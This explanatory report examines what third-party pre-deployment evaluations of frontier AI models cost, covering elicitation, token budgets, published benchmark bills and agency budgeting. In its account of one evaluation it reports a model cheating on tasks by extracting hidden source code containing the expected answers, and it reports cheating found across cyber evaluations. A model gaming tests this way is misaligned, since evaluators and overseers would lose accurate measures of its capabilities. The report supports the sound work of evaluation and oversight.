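# What a third-party evaluation of a frontier AI model costs, and how many models an oversight budget can cover

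## What an evaluation consists of and what has to be paid for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer makes it, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers test these models themselves before release. In a third-party evaluation, an outside government institute, nonprofit, university or firm tests the model. If the developer gives the evaluator access before release, the test is called a pre-deployment evaluation.

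Britain and the United States both have government evaluators. The British AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it studied more than 30 systems in its first two years. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. The best-documented nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which runs on donations and mostly studies what models can do without human help.

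These bodies organize their work by risk domain, or type of danger. The British institute tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, whether it gives useful help with dangerous chemistry and biology, and whether it has the skills to copy itself or escape human control. It also attacks the safeguards that developers add to prevent misuse and studies effects on society such as persuasion and emotional dependence.

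The methods differ greatly in price. The cheaper ones include question sets that a computer grades. The institute's chemistry and biology sets each hold more than 280 open-ended questions, and it normally repeats every task ten times per model, so the two sets produce over 5,600 answers per model. Other tests use agents, models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or browser. The expensive methods include expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and human uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. In one uplift study, the institute asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol of those with only the internet.

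### One evaluation from access to report

METR has described its routine in some detail, and its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the routine under strain.

An evaluation starts with access to the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a second "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text of the model's intermediate reasoning. METR got all of this through an API, an interface that lets the evaluator's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Evaluators can ask for more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further, and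 white-box access, which opens the internals fully. Deeper access can raise or lower the cost of an evaluation. Evaluators who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word need fewer samples for a sound result, but they also need time to use the extra access.

The next step is setup. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes staff arranging access controls, debugging the new interface and trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. They use these tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Evaluators call this work elicitation, which means finding the setup in which a model shows its full ability. The British institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a well-known software engineering test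 by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. Evaluators keep the practice tasks separate from the scored tasks, because tuning a setup on the test itself would overstate what the model can do.

Then the evaluators launch the runs, each of which is one attempt by a model at one task. METR makes six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, because the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest. Every run has a token budget, the most tokens the model may use before the evaluator stops it. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one, and developers charge by the token. Inference spending is the money spent on running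 a finished model rather than training it. Some of it is wasted because METR often has to restart runs when its infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need repair.

Scoring is automatic where the task allows it. A cyber task may hide a string of text, a "flag", in a target computer, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. For open-ended answers, Britain's AI Security Institute has another model grade against a rubric that domain experts wrote. It calibrates that grader against scores from human experts, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024).

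People still have to read the runs. Software can flag suspect ones, but at METR several human reviewers then check them and settle the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, a difference of more than twentyfold. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. The British AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability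 evaluations.

The last step is writing the report, which takes judgement as well as calculation. METR had no reliable number, so it used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's legal and communications teams then had to approve the text before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

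### Three depths of evaluation

People use the word "evaluation" for jobs of very different size, and a price means little until one knows which job it buys.

The shallowest evaluation is a benchmark pass, in which an evaluator runs the model through existing tests and records the scores, with little tuning and little reading of individual runs. The British institute's 2024 plan included a similar "light" tier of quick automated tests across many areas, with low confidence that the scores showed the most the model could do.

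A multi-domain evaluation is a pre-deployment evaluation that covers several risk domains, with elicitation and human review in each. The institute's two upper tiers are in this category. They add hand-built elicitation, new attacks on safeguards and expert red-teaming, and the top tier also includes uplift studies. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol included elicitation and human review but mainly tested software tasks, so its cost is better treated as the cost of one part of a multi-domain evaluation.

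The institute devised its tiers to fit rigorous testing into tight timelines, especially before release. A worrying result in the light tier would trigger the more intensive tiers, and a reassuring one might make those longer and more expensive tests unnecessary. But if a light test misses a dangerous ability, nobody orders the thorough test that would have found it. An agency that budgets for many benchmark passes and a few deep evaluations is relying on this first step, whose reliability the institute listed as an open scientific question.

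The third job is the company assessment, an outside review of a developer's models, safeguards and practices together. The leading example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it required access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how those companies use them. METR wants such assessments to happen periodically, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second one, from August to October 2026, separately from its reports on single models. Some evaluators would rather assess companies than individual models. Much of the work can be document review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes reviews in which outsiders trace the reasoning from a developer's evidence to its safety claims without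 any hands-on testing. Such a review takes staff time and almost no inference.

### The cost of one model

Lawmakers are creating pressure to put a price on evaluations. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers American proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. An agency with a duty to test models would typically get a yearly budget but have to test each model as it is released, so it needs a price per model to know how many it can cover. That price would also let the agency fix an outside evaluator's fee before anyone knows the result, which matters for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*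 (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators accept no payment contingent on their findings.

No organization publishes an official price for an evaluation. The British institute reports total funding of £66 million a year, but that also supports research on solutions. NIST reports the number of evaluations but not their costs. METR doesn't charge for its assessments, and companies provide it with access and tokens. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still has to create sustainable ways to fund assessments.

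One can still build a price from its parts:

**Cost per model = (tasks × repeats × cost per run) + (person-weeks × weekly staff cost) + a share of fixed costs**

The first term is inference spending. It grows in proportion to each of its factors, so an evaluator who goes from six repeats to ten pays two thirds more. The cost of a run depends on the task, since an agent working through a long software problem uses far more tokens than a one-paragraph answer. An evaluator covering several domains therefore calculates the product for each group of similar tasks and adds up the results. This term includes practice runs, restarts and the tokens that grading models use. It also includes tokens that a developer donates, valued at the price the evaluator would otherwise have paid. Leaving out donated tokens would make METR's evaluations look far cheaper than they would be for an agency that has to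 buy its own.

The second term covers the people who set up the evaluation, elicit the model's capabilities, review the results and write the report. A person-week is one week of one full-time employee's work. The term also includes outside specialists and participants in uplift studies, at their own rates. The weekly rate may be high because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity. The developer's staff also spend time supporting an evaluation, but the agency's budget doesn't cover that time.

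Fixed costs, such as building tests and maintaining security, do not depend on how many models the evaluator tests in a year. METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks so that it would know how long they take a human. For security, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff refer to unreleased models by codename. The British institute commissions regular attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses. It also designs its tests and drafts the form of its reports before a model arrives. This leaves less to do in the hurried period before release, and staff can reuse much of the work for the next model.

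### Marginal and average cost

The cost per model can vary several-fold depending on how one chooses to share out the fixed costs. The marginal cost is what one more model adds to the bill once tests, staff and systems exist, which is the first two terms of the formula. The average cost is total spending divided by the number of models evaluated. If *F* is yearly fixed costs, *m* the marginal cost and *N* the number of models, the average is *m* + *F*/*N*.

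A hypothetical agency has fixed costs of $4.8 million a year. For each model, it runs each of 200 tasks five times at $20 a run, which comes to $20,000. Its staff also spend 20 person-weeks on the model at $5,000 a week, or $100,000. The marginal cost of evaluating a model is therefore $120,000.

| Models a year (invented example) | Total spending | Average cost | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
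| 5 | $5.4 million | $1,080,000 | $120,000 |
| 10 | $6.0 million | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| 20 | $7.2 million | $360,000 | $120,000 |
| 40 | $9.6 million | $240,000 | $120,000 |

In a year with ten models, the agency could correctly report a cost of $120,000 for each additional evaluation or an average of $600,000. A planner who divides a $6 million budget by $120,000 would expect 50 evaluations, but the fixed costs leave money for only ten. The average would mislead a planner deciding how to use an extra $1.2 million, which would pay for ten more evaluations rather than two. The average also falls to $360,000 when the agency goes from ten models to twenty, even though the agency is no more efficient.

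The flat marginal cost in the last column is a simplification. Twenty models need 400 person-weeks, the working year of eight or nine people. An agency with five evaluators cannot evaluate an eleventh model for $120,000 if nobody is free to test it. It has to recruit first, and at some size it also needs additional managers and secure computing, which raises its fixed costs. Evaluators already report that capacity limits which models they cover.

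## Published bills for running benchmarks

Academic groups and independent testers have published itemised costs for inference, the first term of the formula. These are the costs of running benchmarks, most of which measure general ability rather than dangerous capabilities. They are still a useful guide to what affects the price of a cyber or biology test, because that also includes spending on tokens, scaffolds and repeat runs.

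### Tests made of questions

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind Stanford's HELM benchmark, lists what it cost to test each of 30 models on questions covering subjects from reading comprehension to bias and disinformation. API fees ran from $85 to $10,926 per model. The testers ran the downloadable models themselves, using between 540 and 4,200 hours per model on GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Hugging Face's article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a total of roughly $100,000 for all 30 models.

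The $85 covered only a partial test of a code-writing model, which answered about 60,000 queries, a tenth as many as most of the others. Among the models that took the whole set through a paid API, the cheapest cost $168. Nearly all of the remaining spread came from differences in the price per token. OpenAI's davinci and ada models each processed about 422 million tokens, at a cost of $8,440 for davinci and $169 for ada.

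By early 2025, the number of tokens a model produced also affected the bill, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and the tester pays for those steps. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, the test lab Artificial Analysis ran seven popular benchmarks on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its older GPT-4o. o1 produced more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767 to test, while GPT-4o produced about 5.5 million and cost $109. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $1,485. The lab spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, an average of about $433 each, and around $2,400 on more than 80 non-reasoning models, an average of at most about $30 each.

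Those prices are for models that developers have since replaced several times. *PlaylistEval* (2026) reports a more recent bill, for testing models as judges of very long video. Running 17 models once each on 630 pairs cost $340 in total. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive at $82 for 67.5 million tokens, or about $1.22 per million, compared with $20 per million for davinci in 2022. At Gemini's rate, the tokens that davinci used in HELM would cost about $510. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different mixes of input and output tokens, but a question test of moderate size now costs tens or hundreds of dollars even on an expensive model.

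### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A HELM query used about 700 tokens on average. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs that used 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and cost about $40,000 at September 2025 prices.

The bill averages $1.84 per run and $4,444 per model. Testing a typical model once would cost less than that per-model average, because the team tested several models with more than one scaffold and at more than one level of reasoning effort. In all, it made 186 passes through a benchmark, at an average of about $215 each. Costs also varied widely between models. The table gives the cost of one pass by three of them, using a scaffold made for each benchmark except TAU-bench, for which the team used a general-purpose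 one.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web errands) | 33 | $385 | $42 | $2.18 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | $412 | $32 | $12.46 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $1,307 | $360 | $18.82 |
| Online Mind2Web (live websites) | 300 | not run | $171 | $5.03 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $625 | $194 | $5.23 |
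| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | $33 | $18 | $0.19 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | $1,790 | $163 | $4.72 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $180 | $53 | $2.00 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $276 | $64 | $1.46 |
| **Total** | | **$5,010** | **$1,096** | **$52** |

GPT-5 cost about $1 per run, Opus 4.1 about $6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 5 cents. Including Online Mind2Web would have made the Opus total about five times higher. Kapoor and colleagues left it out after estimating that this benchmark alone would cost about $20,000 with Opus, half as much as they spent on the whole leaderboard. Some of the other figures are too high because the software-repair scaffold reuses text that the model has already processed, and the team counted that text at full price although developers charge less for it.

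The choice of scaffold can affect cost almost as much as the choice of model. The leaderboard's best-known comparison is between two agents on Online Mind2Web that differ in both. GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and completed 42% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40%. The second agent cost nine times as much, and chance could explain the gap in accuracy. With Sonnet 4 in both scaffolds, Browser-Use cost 6.4 times as much as SeeAct ($1,577 against $246) and scored three percentage points higher. With GPT-5 in both, Browser-Use cost 4.3 times as much and scored ten points lower.

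An evaluator can't choose a scaffold on price alone. On the software-repair test, the general-purpose scaffold cut GPT-5's bill from $163 to $58, but the model's success rate fell from 46% to 12%. In a test for dangerous abilities, using the cheaper scaffold would have hidden most of what the model could do. Paying for more reasoning doesn't reliably help either, as Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The bill for one pass in the final setup also leaves out the cost of the elicitation needed to find that setup.

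The Exgentic project found an even larger spread. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes the project as a comparison of five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, the work cost $22,000, and the most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. If the team ran all 150 combinations of agent design, model and benchmark, each cost about $147 on average. Part of the 33-fold spread, which Hugging Face treats as evidence about scaffolds, probably comes from token prices, because configurations in a comparison like this also differ in their models. The choice of model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the choice of agent design did.

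*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) has a table of estimated costs for three tests, including one of a dangerous ability. The tests come from Inspect Evals, a free collection of more than 70 that Britain's AI Security Institute created with two partners. The estimates are based on token counts and the prices of 23 April 2025.

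| Test | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | $81.27 | $1.09 | $0.57 |
| Cybench (attacks on computer systems) | $197.14 | $1.57 | $2.26 |
| GAIA Level 3 (the hardest research questions) | $1,265.02 | $9.37 | $15.11 |

Running GAIA Level 3 once cost 135 times as much with GPT-4.5 as with DeepSeek-R1. An agency that tests frontier models will often pay the prices in the left-hand column, because developers tend to charge most for their newest and largest models. Even so, a single run of a well-known cybersecurity test cost less than $200.

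### Tests that take a day per task

Benchmarks cost even more to run when each task takes an agent many hours. Such tests matter for assessing whether AI could automate AI research, one of the dangers that evaluators study.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 recent machine learning papers and asked them to reproduce the results without seeing the original code. A 12-hour run with o1 on one paper cost about $400 in API fees, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading added $66 a paper because another model had to check each attempt against a long list of criteria, which brought the fees to $9,320. Renting the GPUs adds about $360, at the $1.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for the type each agent used. Hugging Face rounds the total to about $9,500.

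That is the price of one run per paper. Starace and colleagues made three, which would cost about $28,000 at o1's price. Using o1 as the grader would have raised the grading cost from $66 to $830 a paper, more than the run itself cost, for almost no gain in accuracy. Human experts would have needed tens of hours to grade each paper.

*MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine learning model for a given problem. An agent works on each one for up to 24 hours with its own GPU, so one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours. OpenAI's o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per pass. Hugging Face prices a pass at about $5,500, including $2,700 for the GPUs. The benchmark's standard is three passes, which would cost about $16,500. Its developers ran 16 passes with o1-preview, which would cost about $88,000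 at the same rates.

Some of that money went on a GPU that may have done little to improve the results. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and the differences are within the margin of error. A more capable model might make better use of the hardware, so an evaluator can't assume that the next model would score as well without a GPU as with one.

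Two papers from 2026 report lower costs. *ResearchGym* (2026), which sets agents real AI research problems, estimates a little over $300 in API fees and about $360 in GPU time for the full benchmark. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested agents on PaperBench and a short version of MLE-bench and reports average costs between $4.90 and $54.90 per task. Even the highest average is far below the $400 it cost to run o1 on one PaperBench paper. The agents and models differ, so these figures don't show that the same work has become cheaper.

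Grading can also account for most of the cost of a simple test. *GISTBench* (2026) measures how well models infer people's interests from their behaviour. Producing one small model's answers took 54 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, and grading them took 108 hours. Grading would be a smaller share of the bill for a frontier model, which costs more to run.

### Why repeated runs multiply the bill

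Most of these bills covered a single run of the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so repeating most of their evaluations to measure the uncertainty was too expensive. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) compares a new agent with previously published MLE-bench scores because running the full benchmark on the rival systems would have cost too much. *Praxist* (2026) reports one run through the 75 competitions and doesn't estimate how much the result would vary between runs.

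Running each task once gives weak evidence because agents are inconsistent. Hugging Face reports that an agent's success rate on a version of TAU-bench can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it must solve the same task in all eight attempts. The lower number is more useful to a company that wants to use the agent. Evaluators of dangerous abilities usually need to know whether a model can succeed at least once in several attempts, since an attacker may be able to try many times and need only one success. In *MLE-bench*, GPT-4o won a medal in 8.7% of competitions with one attempt and 17% with six, so an evaluator who made only one attempt per task would have reported about half the success rate that a persistent user could get.

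Hugging Face works out the cost of repeating the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times:

**$40,000 × 8 = $320,000**

That would take about 174,000 runs and cost about $35,600 per model. The cost of running a single model once through each benchmark would rise from $1,096 to about $8,800 for GPT-5, and from $5,010 to about $40,000 for Opus 4.1. Eight passes through PaperBench with o1 would cost about $76,000.

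No statistical rule requires eight passes, and whether eight is a good choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In a hypothetical test of 50 tasks, the model always solves a third of them, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, which is roughly the pattern METR found in GPT-5 on tasks of medium length. The expected score is 50%. If the evaluator cares only about these 50 tasks, one pass has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 4 percentage points, and eight passes reduce it to 1.4.

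But the 50 tasks are usually a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, and another 50 would have given a different score. When that uncertainty is included, eight passes reduce the standard error only from 7.1 points to 6.0. Running 400 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2.5. More tasks are therefore better than repeated passes for measuring general ability, if somebody has already built them.

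Abbas and colleagues describe a way to choose the number of repeats from a small trial. The evaluator runs 100 questions ten times each and calculates two quantities. One is the average variance of the model's score on the same question, E[σ²]. The other is the variance between the average scores of different questions, Var(x̄). The number of repeats, *K*, is high enough when

**E[σ²] / *K* ≪ Var(x̄)**

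At that point, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test, so further repeats add little precision. In the 50-task example, the left side is half the right side with one pass, an eighth with four, and a sixteenth with eight. Four passes would cost half as much as eight.

Repeating a benchmark takes much less compute when the questions are short. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) put 120 mathematics questions to 20 models 80 times each. The 192,000 answers took 7,445 GPU-hours, or about 372 per model. A single pass through MLE-bench takes almost five times as many GPU-hours as one model's 80 passes through these questions.

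### How far a test can shrink

An evaluator can offset the cost of repeats by using fewer tasks, and the savings are very large for question sets. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) recalculated HELM's rankings of 37 models from smaller and smaller samples of its 65,000 core questions. The rankings hardly changed when they cut the computation by a factor of 100, and in some cases 200. According to Hugging Face, other researchers have reduced MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

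Cutting questions works because HELM had far more than a ranking needs. The standard error of a score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a random sample of 65,000 gives a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and a sample of 650 gives 2 points. That is still small enough to separate models whose scores are ten points apart, as many of HELM's were. Perlitz and colleagues found that the ranking stayed stable when they kept every subject and asked fewer questions in each, but became unreliable when they dropped whole subjects.

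The method is least reliable for the models that a frontier evaluator tests. Models ranked next to each other on HELM often changed places even when all the questions were used, and Perlitz and colleagues concluded that the benchmark could not reliably identify the best model. Their cheaper procedure gives every model a short test first, then spends more on those near the top. An agency that tests only leading models would spend most of its money at that second stage, so its bill would fall by much less than a factor of a hundred. If a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model has a certain capability, the agency also has to know whether the model has it, which a ranking doesn't show.

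Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to begin with. The nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have between 33 and 307 each, so a hundredfold cut would leave three tasks in the largest and none in the smallest. Some have already been cut down. The software-repair benchmark uses 50 of the original 500 tasks, and running Opus 4.1 once on the full set would have cost about $17,900 at the same rate per task. Small samples are also noisier because each task takes many steps, and a chance event early on can change the outcome.

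According to Hugging Face, the best published method for reducing the cost of agent benchmarks keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly all or nearly no agents solve contribute little to a ranking. The method cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and leaves the order of the agents much the same. Running the leaderboard with eight repeats would then cost between $91,000 and $160,000 instead of $320,000, which is still more than twice the price of the original single pass.

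This filter removes the tasks that earlier agents almost always failed, which is a drawback for safety testing because a dangerous new ability would first appear on those tasks. An evaluator could use the filter to compare models cheaply but would have to keep the hardest tasks in the test.

Hugging Face found no general way to shrink tests in which the agent trains its own models, such as MLE-bench. Benchmark developers can offer a lighter version, but it measures something different. A version of PaperBench that checks the code without running it costs about $4,200 rather than $9,500. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, and Starace and colleagues recommend the lighter one only as a noisy first indication.

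### What the bills leave out

Staff time is the largest cost missing from these bills. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. At the hypothetical rate of $5,000 a week used earlier, setting up nine benchmarks would cost $45,000, more than the leaderboard spent on inference. The software reduced the work to hours per benchmark, but the team first had to write it and then repair it whenever a developer changed an API. Staff also have to check the results for faults. The team spent about $1,000 testing models on TAU-bench before discovering that the scaffold contained answers from the test, and had to discard those results.

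The bills also exclude the cost of creating the tests. Anyone can download PaperBench, but experts spent several weeks on the grading criteria for each of its 20 papers. An agency that wants to test for a danger no public benchmark covers has to pay for similar work itself.

The published bills include almost no safeguard testing. None of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks covers cybersecurity or measures how well a model resists misuse. Inspect Evals includes AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, but the published cost table omits it. Even if the table listed AgentHarm, the price would cover only a fixed list of requests, not expert red-teaming.

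The answers to public tests may also be public. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which a web-browsing agent came across the answer to its task online, sometimes in a published copy of the benchmark. Models can also learn the answers during training. Evaluators therefore need private tasks, but outsiders have no standard way to get access to existing private test sets, according to Abbas and colleagues. An agency must negotiate with each owner or write its own tasks, and it must keep the tasks secret for as long as it wants to use them.

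## How much inference a sound test needs, and where its price is heading

Every cost in the previous section depends on how long the testers let a model work on an unsolved task before stopping it. A low token budget saves money, but a model that runs out of tokens scores zero, the same as a model that could never have solved the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run several experiments to measure how much ability evaluators miss by stopping too early.

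### What happens when the token budget grows

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint tests with Irregular, a firm that runs cyber evaluations of AI models. Each organization ran part of its private task set on frontier models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. No model can hold 50 million tokens in view at once, so AISI also gave the models a compaction tool to keep track of a long history in limited space.

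Larger token budgets helped the older models a little and the newer ones much more. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens, so a small gain can take as many additional tokens as the entire budget before it.

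Cyber tasks might be unusual in this respect, since a model can try an attack and see at once whether it worked. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked at other fields in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same scaffold. Each model attempted each of 398 tasks ten times, for 23,880 runs in total. A model could submit an answer, then revise it or try something else. In half the runs the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only acknowledged the submission. The table compares the largest budget typically used in published tests with the larger one used in this study.

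| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
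| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because testers already run them with large token budgets. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks and varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it wasn't. HealthBench scores barely rose with a token budget 600 times larger. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help where a model can search, use tools and check its own work, although a different scaffold might have raised scores on the medical questions more.

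They also added AISI's data from two cyber tests. In one, ten models each attempted 71 short tasks five times. All ten were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so even that budget gives only a lower bound on what they can do. None of the seven tests measures dangerous biology or chemistry, so an evaluator planning a long-answer biology test doesn't know whether it will be like HealthBench, where a small budget is enough, or like Humanity's Last Exam.

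An evaluator could also spend the same tokens on ten short runs instead of one long one. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of ten short attempts succeeded on 61% of questions, compared with 42% for a single long attempt. On FrontierMath the figures were 65% and 63%, and the three newest models that McFadyen and colleagues name there did worse with ten short runs. On tasks in a software environment, splitting the budget helped only when the total was close to the largest they tested. Many short runs are therefore a poor substitute for long ones in the agent tests where long runs cost the most.

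Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, using 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving across that range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank.

AISI's July 2026 study, *More compute, more capability*, reports the effect as a change in the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes on AISI's narrow cyber tasks with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For frontier models, the same increase in tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

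The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI finds the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. An agency that stayed with the old limit to keep its results comparable would underestimate both how capable the newest models are and how fast they are improving. However, a METR note on ways to measure agents quotes AISI's explanation that without the low limit, the models solve too much of the suite for anyone to calculate a horizon.

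### The price of long cyber runs

A single run at these budgets costs a modest amount. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns cost under $1 on average for easier challenges and up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

The longest cyber tests are ranges, simulated computer networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. The model was still making progress as it approached the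 limit of 100 million tokens. No model that AISI tested had finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR makes about 1,000 runs for one time-horizon estimate, so the price of 1,000 runs is a useful basis for comparison.

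| Price per run | What the price refers to | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Average run on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, 50-million-token limit | $10,000 |
| $60 | Upper limit for a run on the same tasks | $60,000 |
| $85 | Range run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85,000 |

The first row is the best guide to the cost of a suite of short cyber tasks. The $60,000 in the second row would be the total only if every run cost as much as the most expensive one, but it is a useful safety margin for an evaluator who doesn't know how a new model will behave. The third row overstates what anyone needs to spend on ranges, because 1,000 range runs would mean ten attempts at each of 100 different ranges.

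AISI's own testing is smaller. It usually runs each of the 96 narrow tasks in its full suite five times, which costs $4,800 at $10 a run. Ten attempts at The Last Ones cost $850, and ten at a second range called Cooling Tower would bring the total to about $6,500. This estimate is for models of the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 generation. Testing would cost more for a model that has a higher price per token or that keeps working productively up to the limit instead of solving tasks early.

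Token counts alone are a poor guide to cost. A range run uses about 870 times as many tokens as the average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard but costs only about 46 times as much. This is probably partly because providers discount text the model has already processed, and an agent on a long task resends its history at every step. Multiplying 100 million tokens by a model's list price for new text would greatly overestimate the cost.

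### Cost per success

An evaluator also has to decide how many dollars of failed attempts to pay for before concluding that a model can't do something. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

**Cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs**

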